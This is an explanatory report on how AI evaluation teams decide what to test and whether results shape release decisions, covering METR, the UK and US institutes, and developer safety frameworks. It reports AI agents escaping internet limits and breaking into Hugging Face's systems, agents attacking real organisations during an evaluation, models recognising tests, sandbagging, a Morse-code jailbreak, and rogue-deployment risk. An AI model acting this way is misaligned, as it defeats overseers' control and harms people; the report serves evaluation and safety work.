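# How AI evaluation teams choose what to evaluate, and whether their reports inform deployment decisions

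## What are AI evaluations, and which decisions could they inform?

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. AI companies evaluate their models before release and often afterwards. Non-profit groups, government institutes and university researchers evaluate them too, and together they publish many reports. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, defines AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and how they affect society, in order to inform decisions about their use.

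The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, states that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. But a company can test a model carefully, publish every result, and still release it on a date it picked months earlier, for reasons that no test result could have changed. Distinguishing that company from one whose tests affected its decision requires some vocabulary.

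### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can troubleshoot complicated laboratory procedures in virology. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, built it with the Center for AI Safety. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3, the top-scoring model in 2025, reached 43.8%. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the question behind the test is whether the most capable models could enable malicious people to do dangerous virology. A high score doesn't settle this, because it shows only that a model can supply one of the things they would need, and honest researchers need the same help.

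A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has several options. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) contains a simple test of risk aversion, which offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5. A model can calculate these averages correctly and still choose the $10 every time, and an arithmetic score would not reveal that tendency. Tendencies relevant to safety include dishonesty. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a programming model, includes virology questions as a capability test and a propensity test for honesty, which checks whether the model's output contradicts what it learned in training.

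*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from scientists in several countries, explains why to evaluate both a model's capabilities and its propensities. A dangerous capability creates the hazard, and the model's propensity to use it affects how likely the harm is.

Both kinds of test can mislead. A low capability score may only mean that testers did a poor job of drawing out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A reassuring propensity score may mean that the model recognised the test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had this second problem with Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model stated so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

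Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as filters, access limits and monitoring. To test them, an evaluator might reword one forbidden request in hundreds of ways and count how many versions get an answer. But nobody can try every way of disguising a request. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records that one system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when the request came in Morse code, and that researchers discovered this only after its release.

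Evaluators can test more than one version of the same model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers tests of the version that OpenAI meant to launch and of a "railfree" version that does not refuse requests. Testing the railfree version gives a better measure of what the model knows, while testing the launch version gives a better measure of what a customer could get out of it.

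### Who evaluates

Developers' own teams have the easiest access to a model and can test it during training. An outside evaluator is anyone who tests a model they did not develop. Two prominent non-profits in this field are METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) and SecureBio. METR says its job is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It studies how well models work autonomously, reviews developers' arguments about risk and investigates incidents. SecureBio says its assessments are meant to give decision-makers reliable information. A report that serves one of these audiences well may be of little help to the other.

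Governments have their own evaluation institutes. The UK AI Security Institute also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has issued a template for evaluation reports. The EU's AI Office and institutes in France and Singapore belong to an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, the AAIMES Network. The network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists making evaluations useful for deployment decisions as one aim of reporting.

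Academics mostly evaluate models to understand them. Burden and colleagues classify evaluators by purpose rather than employer, so they count a company employee with that motive as a researcher too. They also point out a common confusion over the term "capability evaluation". Developers and regulators use it for a test that helps to show whether a system is safe to deploy, while companies that adopt AI use it for a test of whether a system can automate a task in their organisation.

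### The decisions

A developer faces roughly the following decisions in the life of a model, and a test result could affect any of them.

1. Continue training, or stop. In the version of OpenAI's rules that Bengio and colleagues compared with others in February 2026, a "Critical" level of ability means a halt to further development until safeguards reach a set standard.
2. Allow internal deployment, which is use of the model by the developer's own staff and systems. This often happens well before any public release, and it carries risks of its own. OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing in 2026 and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
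3. Release the model to some customers or to all of them. A developer can begin with a small group, or offer access only through its own servers, which leaves more room to respond to misuse.
4. Add safeguards as a condition of release.
5. Delay the release, for more tests or for repairs.
6. Withdraw a model that is already in use. A flaw like the Morse code one comes to light too late for anything except new safeguards or withdrawal.

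*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators have largely tested models through external interfaces shortly before deployment. By then the developer has usually decided whether to keep training the model, and often whether its own staff may use it.

Evaluations can also inform regulators' decisions. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", so a measurement of capability can determine which rules a developer must follow. One of those duties is to evaluate the model for systemic risks. A consortium that includes SecureBio will supply the European Commission with biological evaluations over three years. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks.

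Companies that buy AI models or build products on them also have to choose between models, decide which tasks to give them, and decide whether to switch when a new version appears. Small differences in scores can mislead these companies. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of scores to expect on similar sets of questions) of 74% to 89%. A rival that answers 87 correctly falls within that range, so the buyer may have no statistical reason to prefer it.

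### The documents

Evaluation results reach the public mainly in system cards, which developers publish with their models. A system card covers the model's pre-release tests, training, and known limits.

In a risk report, the writer goes further and uses test results and other evidence to argue for a conclusion about how much danger one or more models pose. Anthropic has published several. In March 2026 METR, an outside organisation, reviewed one about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A safety case is similar. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use.

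Developers use safety frameworks to set out which dangers they test for and what they will do at given results. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of the rules in these frameworks have an if-then form. For instance, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Some developers define their thresholds in words, as OpenAI did with abilities that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". xAI tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A benchmark score is easier for an outsider to check, but it may be a poorer measure of the danger.

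Older fields use the word "evaluation" differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standards, in which "risk evaluation" means comparing a risk with the organisation's own criteria and deciding whether to accept it. Gathering information about the risk belongs to an earlier step, risk analysis. By these definitions, most of what AI companies call evaluation is risk analysis, and someone still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

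### Three ways to use a finding

Researchers have long worried that evaluations go unused. In the 1800s, Boston tested a sample of its pupils on their school subjects but dropped the tests after two years because nobody used the results. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) describes this case and traces how researchers studying social programmes in the 1970s came to distinguish three kinds of use.

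Instrumental use means using a finding to make a decision. Robert Rich, who studied US federal officials, counted only cases where the official could document specifically how the knowledge had served a decision or solved a problem. AI has at least one good candidate from 2025, when several companies tested new models, could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

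Conceptual use changes how people think, but can't be traced to a particular action. The sociologist Carol Weiss called this "enlightenment" in 1977 and argued that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Conaway, whose career has been in connecting research with policy, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. For example, a health official might read that a chatbot outscored most virologists in their own specialties, and from then on treat expert laboratory advice as something anyone can get. That change in thinking may shape a budget three years later, even though no release depended on it.

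Symbolic use means using an evaluation for appearances, and Karin Knorr described two forms of it. In the first, an official may announce an evaluation to signal that something is happening while the real remedy is delayed. A government would be doing this with AI if it launched a testing programme in place of a promised safety rule. In the second, which is more common, people use findings to defend a decision they made on other grounds. A developer would be doing this if it fixed its launch date, then commissioned a brief outside test and quoted the favourable result in its system card.

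Donald Pelz, another researcher of the period, admitted that the boundaries between these uses are blurry. On his account, evidence has an instrumental use if it persuades someone to choose option A over option B. If the person had already chosen B and the evidence strengthens their belief in B, the use is conceptual. If they show the evidence to a committee to justify B, the use is symbolic. Different people at one company could easily use the same test report in all three ways within a week.

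### When a result informs a decision

From here on, we say that a test result informed a decision if a different result would have led to a different decision. The different result must be one that the test could realistically have produced, and everything else the decision-maker knew must stay the same. A test that hasn't been run yet is decision-relevant if at least one possible result would change what the decision-maker does.

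This criterion is broader than Pelz's instrumental use. A reassuring result can inform a release that went ahead on schedule, provided that a bad result would have stopped it, so counting only the launches that changed would understate the influence of evaluations. Counting every safeguard added after an alarming result could overstate it. The biological safeguards of 2025 meet the criterion if the companies would have left them off after reassuring results. The if-then rules suggest that they would have, but a company that had already built the filters might have switched them on anyway.

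The criterion is harder to apply when several reports support the same conclusion. If five reports all point to the same danger, reversing any one of them might not change the decision, even though reversing all five would. Judged separately, none of the five informed the decision, which is plainly wrong, so in such cases the criterion has to apply to the reports together. Weiss had a similar idea when she wrote of information that "accretes". In 1987 she and the evaluator Michael Quinn Patton argued in public over how often anyone uses evaluations. Weiss looked for cases where the evaluation was the only or overriding basis for a decision, whereas Patton accepted looser influence. Alkin and King attribute much of the disagreement to the programmes each had studied. Weiss worked with large agencies and legislatures, and Patton with small local projects where a finding could lead to a modest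 adjustment. A frontier AI release seems much more like Weiss's cases.

The criterion also misses what Patton later called process use, in which people learn from taking part in an evaluation, regardless of its findings. For example, an engineer who repairs a filter while preparing for testing makes the model safer before there are any results to act on.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a different evaluation result would have led to a different decision. At best, a few executives know the answer or it can be found in internal messages. Those executives also have a reason to describe the tests as decisive, since that makes the release look careful. The system card doesn't help much, because it comes out with the model, after the decision. Outside evaluators rarely see the deliberations either. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established mechanism for validating, before release,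 a developer's decision to accept a risk.

A developer's safety framework is the closest thing to a public record of what it would have done if its evaluation results had been different, because the framework's if-then rules state in advance how the developer would respond to different results. But the developer may not follow those rules. There are still few external checks on compliance, and researchers who examined earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies found that the companies had kept them unevenly.

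## How can a team with limited resources decide what to test?

An evaluation team that is still planning its tests is better placed than an outsider reviewing a past release, since it can ask, before running a test, what the decision-maker would do in response to each possible result. It has good reason to ask, because every test uses staff time, computing power and days of access to the model, and there is always more it could test.

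### Start from the decision

INESIA, France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, recommends that a team first settle what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. It then recommends running lightweight tests to find out quickly whether there is anything to pursue in depth, and making the limits of the work clear when reporting it. INESIA published this advice in July 2026 in a post called *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA opened in January 2025 and brings together four French bodies, according to LNE (2025), the measurement laboratory that is one of them.

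It is usually easy to name the decision a test is meant to inform, such as whether to release a model, and the audience for the results, such as the release committee. It is much harder to say what the committee will do if the model scores above a given threshold. If the team can't say, either the test has no bearing on the decision or the committee hasn't worked out what it cares about. Either problem is worth discovering before the team spends a month on the test.

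A team that names the decision also knows when it needs results, and a rough answer before then is more useful than an exact one afterwards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so a team that plans its tests around the public launch may be too late for the most important decisions. IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice*, which draws on the experience of organisations using AI, describes practitioners who aim for enough clarity, at the right time, to decide whether to continue, adapt or pause.

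The AAIMES Network, to which INESIA contributed its post, gives more detailed instructions in its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can grade. They should begin with their reason for evaluating, such as comparing several models or assessing the risk that people will misuse one for hacking. Next they define exactly what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and write down what they are leaving out. Then they check that the test measures what they defined.

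They survey the public benchmarks only after that. They read some of each benchmark's questions themselves and ask whether it is too easy or too hard to tell models apart, whether the model may have seen the answers in training, and how much the benchmark costs to run. The network also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to favour what a machine can score easily over what they wanted to know. This risk is probably greatest for teams short of money, since the easily scored tests are also cheap.

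The network defines a purpose more loosely than INESIA does. "Comparing the capabilities of different AI models" counts as a purpose in its guide, even if nobody is choosing between the models. A team could follow every step and still produce an excellent measurement that no one needs. The network built on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and that draft comes closer to preventing this. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that it recommends evaluators document how people will use the results as well as what the test measures.

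### Working back from the decision-maker

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written by four practitioners at the security company Pattern Labs, is the fullest published account of how to get from a decision to a test. It follows one case from start to finish. A decision-maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure.

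1. **The decision process.** The team asks who will read the results and what else they will consider. In this case experts will analyse the results and then decide, so the test needn't produce an automatic verdict. The decision-maker cares only about the coming year and about one state. If that state has no nuclear plants, nobody has to write a test about nuclear plants.
2. **The threat.** The team asks who might do the harm, and how. The decision-maker is interested in every kind of infrastructure, but only in insiders, meaning developers who already work at these sites.
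3. **The critical capability.** The team looks for abilities that would make a real difference to the attacker, because they remove a bottleneck, cover the hardest part of the job or let one person do far more damage. Insiders can already program and they know the site, so the team drops general programming and outside reconnaissance. It settles on "lateral movement", which means getting from one computer in a network to others while still being able to run malicious code.
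4. **The threshold.** The team decides how much of this ability is dangerous. Code that basic security software would catch is probably harmless here. So the threshold is code that moves through the network and causes damage, for instance by wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. The team can run the attempts against the security products that the state's infrastructure actually uses.

Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while the test is being designed. An argument about what "dangerous" means does much less harm at that stage than after the model has scored 12%.

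The case starts with a vague worry about cybersecurity and ends with a test an engineer could build. Each step that narrows the test saves money but rests on an assumption. If the real attacker is an outsider, the team has left out the skills that the attacker lacked. The 10% figure also needs justification. If an insider could make twenty independent attempts, a 10% success rate would give an 88% chance of at least one success, and even a 1% rate would give 18%. Whether anyone gets twenty attempts depends on how quickly the site notices the first failure, which is a property of the site rather than the model.

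The decision also determines how to score the test. Pass/fail marking gives zero to a model that performs 90% of a procedure correctly and fails at the last step. That is reasonable if the team is worried about a model acting on its own, but separate marks for each stage are more informative if the worry is a model helping a human attacker who could finish the last step without it. A test can also cover material that is irrelevant to the decision. Several groups have tested models' hacking skills with puzzles from CSAW, a student security competition, although some of those puzzles have little to do with security (in one, the solver searches a maze).

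With a fixed budget, a team must also balance the quality of its tests against their number. Gekker and colleagues think both extremes fail, because one excellent test rarely supports a conclusion and many poor ones usually don't either. They recommend some overlap between tests, so that a team can spot a lucky or unlucky result by comparing it with results on similar tests. All of this is practitioners' advice, and Gekker and colleagues leave it to future work to check by experiment whether teams that follow it produce more useful tests.

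### Does every test need a risk model?

The middle part of the Pattern Labs method, which connects an ability to move through a network to a wiped server at a waterworks, is a risk model. A risk model explains how what a test measures could lead to real-world harm. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the AAIMES Network's members agree that every evaluation needs a clear objective, but in February 2026 they left open whether every evaluation should use a risk model. The argument in favour was that a good risk model ties a test to a concrete scenario instead of an abstract ability. The argument against was that many evaluations, such as runs of public benchmarks, aren't about risk.

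Part of this disagreement is about what to count as an evaluation. A company can choose between two translation models without a theory of how a catastrophe could happen, but a decision about safety seems to require one. For example, OpenAI's o3 outscored human specialists on a virology test. That same score is alarming if would-be attackers usually fail because they can't troubleshoot laboratory procedures, but much less so if they usually fail because they can't get the materials.

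A better objection is that a risk model can be wrong, in which case the team may spend its whole budget testing the wrong ability. That is a reason to keep a few tests that don't depend on risk models, and to revise the risk models as results come in. It doesn't show that a team could interpret a safety test without a risk model. Developers of the most advanced models have less freedom here if they follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluations under the code must target specific risks, each with its own risk scenarios.

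### Cheap tests before expensive ones

A team that knows what it wants to measure may still have several tests to choose from. Mougan and colleagues designed their method for regulators deciding which evaluations they can fairly demand of a company, but it suits any team with a limited budget. It borrows the principle of proportionality from EU law, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced.

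An evaluation is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk. That depends on how realistic it is, whether it can detect meaningful changes in ability, how closely it relates to the risk, and how rigorous the measurement is. An evaluation is necessary if no other one gives at least as much information with less burden, which covers money, computing power, and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information.

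Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval tests this ability with few resources. It shows the model the piece of code that contains a planted flaw, help that no real attacker would have. BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work and shows where in an attack a model gets stuck, but the evaluator has to set up several systems to run it. CyberGym covers far more flaws under highly realistic conditions, and it appears to need the most resources. All three pass the necessity test, because each can give some level of information with fewer resources than the others.

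Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the test that needs fewer resources, in which the model is shown where a flaw is and asked to exploit it. A model that can't do this is unlikely to find a flaw unaided, so a clear failure may make further testing unnecessary. Success proves little, so the evaluator then moves on to BountyBench or CyberGym. INESIA recommends the same order. This approach depends on the first test drawing out what the model can do, since a failure caused by poor prompting would end the evaluation too soon. It also saves less on the strongest models, which will often pass the first test and need the more demanding one anyway.

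### What is a test worth?

Mougan and colleagues call weighing information against burden an open challenge. Decision theory has long had a measure for one part of this problem, the value of information. It is the expected loss without the test minus the expected loss with it, where "expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In both cases, the decision-maker picks the option with the lowest expected loss given what they know.

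Suppose that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100, in any unit the team chooses. Safeguards remove the harm completely but always cause a loss of 20. Without a test, the best choice is to release the model without safeguards, because the expected loss is 10% of 100, or 10, rather than 20. Safeguards have the lower expected loss only when the chance of danger is above 20%.

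The team can run Test A, which catches 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones, or Test B, which catches 60% and raises a false alarm on 40%. Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged (of 100) | 90 | 60 |
| Safe models flagged (of 900) | 90 | 360 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 50% | 14% |
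| Cheapest response to a flag | Add safeguards | Release |
| Expected loss per model with the test | 4.6 | 10 |
| Value of the test | 5.4 | 0 |

With Test A, the developer adds safeguards to the 180 flagged models, at a total cost of 3,600. It releases the other 820, and the 10 dangerous ones among them cost 1,000. That comes to 4,600, or 4.6 per model, so the test is worth 5.4. If running it costs more than that, the team shouldn't bother. (A perfect test would be worth 8, which is the most that anyone should pay for any test in this situation.)

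Test B gives some information, but it has no value for this decision. A flag raises the chance of danger from 10% to 14%, which is still below 20%, so the developer releases the model whatever the result.

Test A can be worth nothing too. If the managers have promised customers a launch date and will release whatever the test finds, the expected loss is 10 with or without the test. This is true even if the team makes the test more accurate or publishes its result in full. *Use it or produce it* (Devpolicy Blog, 2026) reports a similar conclusion about aid programmes from Dean Karlan, former chief economist of the US foreign aid agency. Karlan thinks it is a mistake to set evaluation budgets as a share of a programme's cost. He thinks agencies should spend more where evidence could influence a lot of future spending and where they know little, and less where settled politics make the findings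 unlikely to matter.

By the same arithmetic, a weak test can be a good first step. Suppose Screen C catches 99% of dangerous models but also flags half of the safe ones. A flagged model then has an 18% chance of being dangerous, still below 20%, so Screen C alone would not change the release decision. But the team can use it to choose which models to run Test A on. Of the 1,000 models, 549 go on to Test A, which flags 89 dangerous ones and 45 safe ones. The expected loss falls to about 3.8, better than with Test A alone, and the team runs the expensive test roughly half as often. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, and a model that underperforms on purpose might pass both.

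### When the numbers are missing

No evaluation team has figures like these, but a rough range is sometimes enough. Test A has some value whenever the initial chance of danger is between about 3% and 69%. Below that range, safeguards wouldn't be justified even if the test flagged the model, and above it they would be justified even if the result were clean. A team that can only put the chance between 5% and 40% can therefore still conclude that Test A could change the decision. Test B's value depends more on the exact estimate. It is zero at 10% but 3.2 at 20%, and few people could honestly claim to know which of those estimates is right. Where no estimate exists, Mougan and colleagues suggest using early indicators, such as how developers trained the model and how many people will use it.

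The tests' error rates are a worse problem. To learn that a test catches 90% of dangerous models, someone would have to try it on many models already known to be dangerous, and no such collection exists. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results reveal much beyond the settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). If Test A actually catches only half of the dangerous models, its value drops from 5.4 to 2.2, but the team wouldn't know this and would keep treating a clean result as far more reassuring than it is.

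People can also disagree about the losses. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) follows a school of risk research which holds that risk is real but any description of it is "inter-subjective at best", so careful people can describe the same risk differently. The losses also depend on who bears them. If a dangerous release would cost the public 100 but the developer only 15, the developer would do better to release a model it knew was dangerous than to spend 20 on safeguards. Even a perfect test would then be worth nothing to the developer, but it would be worth 8 to a government that could order the safeguards. A test's value therefore depends on who makes the decision, which is another reason to name the decision-maker first.

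The calculation is best for comparing tests and identifying those that couldn't matter. Reporting a test's value as "5.4" probably implies more precision than the inputs support.

Some dangers are left out of the calculation because nobody has thought of them. Gekker and colleagues accept that listing every threat in advance is often unfeasible, and they recommend revising the list as testing goes on. For example, before anyone thought of trying Morse code, no team could have put a probability on the failure of the system that gave out bomb instructions in response to it. A budget based strictly on value of information would therefore have included no money to test for that failure.

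The usual remedy is exploratory testing, in which evaluators try odd inputs, give the model long and untidy tasks, and read through what it did without a fixed idea of what they will find. This often adds a threat to the list, which a later and more careful test can follow up, but it seldom gives an immediate reason to stop a release. It can also improve understanding of the models. AISI gives this as one reason for governments to run evaluations, since repeated tests show officials how abilities and safeguards are changing and let them revise their plans.

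Karlan's rule supports spending some money on exploratory tests, because it directs money to where people know least. The published advice gives no figure for how much to spend. Teams may call a test "exploratory" when they enjoy running it and can't otherwise justify it. A team can partly guard against this by deciding beforehand who will hear about a surprising result, and making sure that person can order a follow-up test or delay a decision while it runs.

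## What do evaluators test in practice, and why?

Most evaluation teams design their tests around a list of dangers chosen in advance. METR's staff choose their own list, ministers and senior officials have a large say in what the British and American institutes work on, and each developer writes its own list into its safety framework. All of these groups say they put severe harm first, but politics, money and convenience can still affect what they include. The best evidence of this influence comes from a study of subjects that the lists mostly leave out, such as bias and energy use.

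### METR

METR, which asks the narrowest question, studies the most advanced AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donors pay for most of this work. METR takes no money from AI companies, although it makes heavy use of free access to their models. It considers independent funding crucial to its freedom to pursue the research it finds most promising.

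METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, describes three lines of work. The first measures what agents can do by themselves and how far they can automate AI research. The second tests monitoring, in which one model tries to catch another misbehaving. In one experiment, a model solves a PhD-level biology problem while secretly working on a mathematics problem, and the monitor has to detect the secret work. The third, risk assessment, was new. METR wanted to assess each company and combine the results to judge whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of loss of control.

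METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February added propensity tests and models' ability to tamper with evaluations as subjects. The two are closely connected because models often recognise a test and behave better during it.

METR made other changes because its existing measurements were becoming less useful. Its best-known measurement, the time horizon, rates a model by how long a person would need to do the tasks the model can complete. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR expanded the set in January 2026, but within weeks the new version was also nearly too easy for the best models. METR had also been running a trial to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. It stopped trusting the method, partly because some programmers declined to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up.

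By the summer METR had finished its first industry-wide assessment, the Frontier Risk Report, using the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. In judging the agents' motives, METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and relied more on incidents, including some that the companies had reported to it privately.

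For risks from misaligned models, METR now thinks that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. This shifts its work towards earlier decisions, such as whether a developer's own staff should use a model and how closely to monitor it. METR can also afford to do more. In late 2025 it was asking for about $5 million for each line of work, and in August 2026 METR's *Updates* announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. METR plans to spend some of it on investigating incidents and tracking how much AI is speeding up AI development.

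### The British and American institutes

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images.

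The announcement may not have ended any testing, and it probably did more to rule out future work on bias than to stop existing work. Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. AISI's first published test results, from May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, the abilities of agents, and safeguards.

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, gives three criteria for choosing what to study. The institute favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced models especially worsen, and problems that a government body is best placed to solve. Its six research areas are hacking, dual-use science (research that could help both honest scientists and attackers), crime, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI's influence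 on people. The list can change as the institute hears from governments, the public and national security agencies.

The third criterion explains some choices that severity alone would not. Many groups could measure how well a model programs, but few can ask the National Cyber Security Centre which attacks on critical infrastructure worry it most. AISI bases its hacking tests on scenarios it develops with such partners, and by May 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests. It also had specialists probe models by hand, because the automated tests often underestimated what a model could do.

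AISI's crime tests were simpler. Staff and government partners wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them to create a large set, and gave them to several models. Another model then marked each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. These tests measure only whether a model complies with a single written request. AISI planned studies with human participants to find out whether the answers would help a criminal more than an internet search would.

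An accident seems to have led evaluators to add another subject in 2026. During a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents at AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In September AISI published a new test of whether models in simulations launch supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies on) without being told to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so more often than the company's earlier models. In October AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack of this kind during the accident.

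In its first year, AISI focused on testing models likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose systems. Most of these models are American, so AISI depends on US companies and, increasingly, the US government for access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

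The American institute has changed more. President Joe Biden's administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to develop standards for transparent, robust and reliable models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a new emphasis on American competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that a September 2026 executive order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and that CAISI is now officially CAISSI.

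NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate. Its national security evaluations will concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", the same three areas named in the June 2025 version. The word "demonstrable" seems to count against including loss of control, which was hard to demonstrate before 2026. However, "such as" allows for other risks, and recent incidents have made loss of control easier to demonstrate.

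CAISI also evaluates adversaries' AI systems. It looks for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and tracks how widely people are adopting foreign models and who is ahead. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and worked with AISI to test the hacking ability of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download before CAISI finished, so the assessment could not have affected the release. It could still inform American policy on foreign models or an agency's choice of model.

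The centre works more cooperatively with American developers. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* traces this work to President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to help protect the private sector from AI security risks. The White House has also become more involved in the centre's management. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre in spring 2026, and that three of its senior staff were due to move to the White House that autumn.

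### Developers

Nobody outside a company has to approve the dangers listed in its safety framework, but an outside evaluator, METR, has helped shape these frameworks, which determine what developers test. METR developed a prototype of the frameworks' if-then approach and promoted it in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". By February 2025, at least eight companies had published such a policy, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR still advises companies on these policies.

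The government has also started to influence what evaluators test. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's president and the heads of several large technology companies signed a White House accord on developing AI safely. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes it as voluntary and "morally binding". The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The accord names four areas that need safeguards: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and unauthorised access to technical systems. The first three match CAISI's list, and the fourth covers incidents like the one that summer in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems.

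METR, two governments and the companies may have drawn up similar lists because they correctly identified the worst dangers, or because they read the same papers and advise one another. Bias, privacy and environmental impact are missing from the accord's four areas and from CAISI's examples, and the UK government explicitly removed bias from AISI's focus. Developers can still test for all three.

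### What developers report about social impacts

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured how often developers publish such tests. They collected 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 post-release sources, most of them by outside evaluators. They scored how much detail each report gave on each of seven social impacts. A score of 0 meant the report left the impact out, 1 meant a vague mention such as "We check for X", 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result properly. The criteria for costs were slightly different because developers report hardware or energy use instead of a test score.

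Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. The study's tables also show which impacts each group neglected.

| Social impact | Release reports that leave it out | Results from outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
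| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

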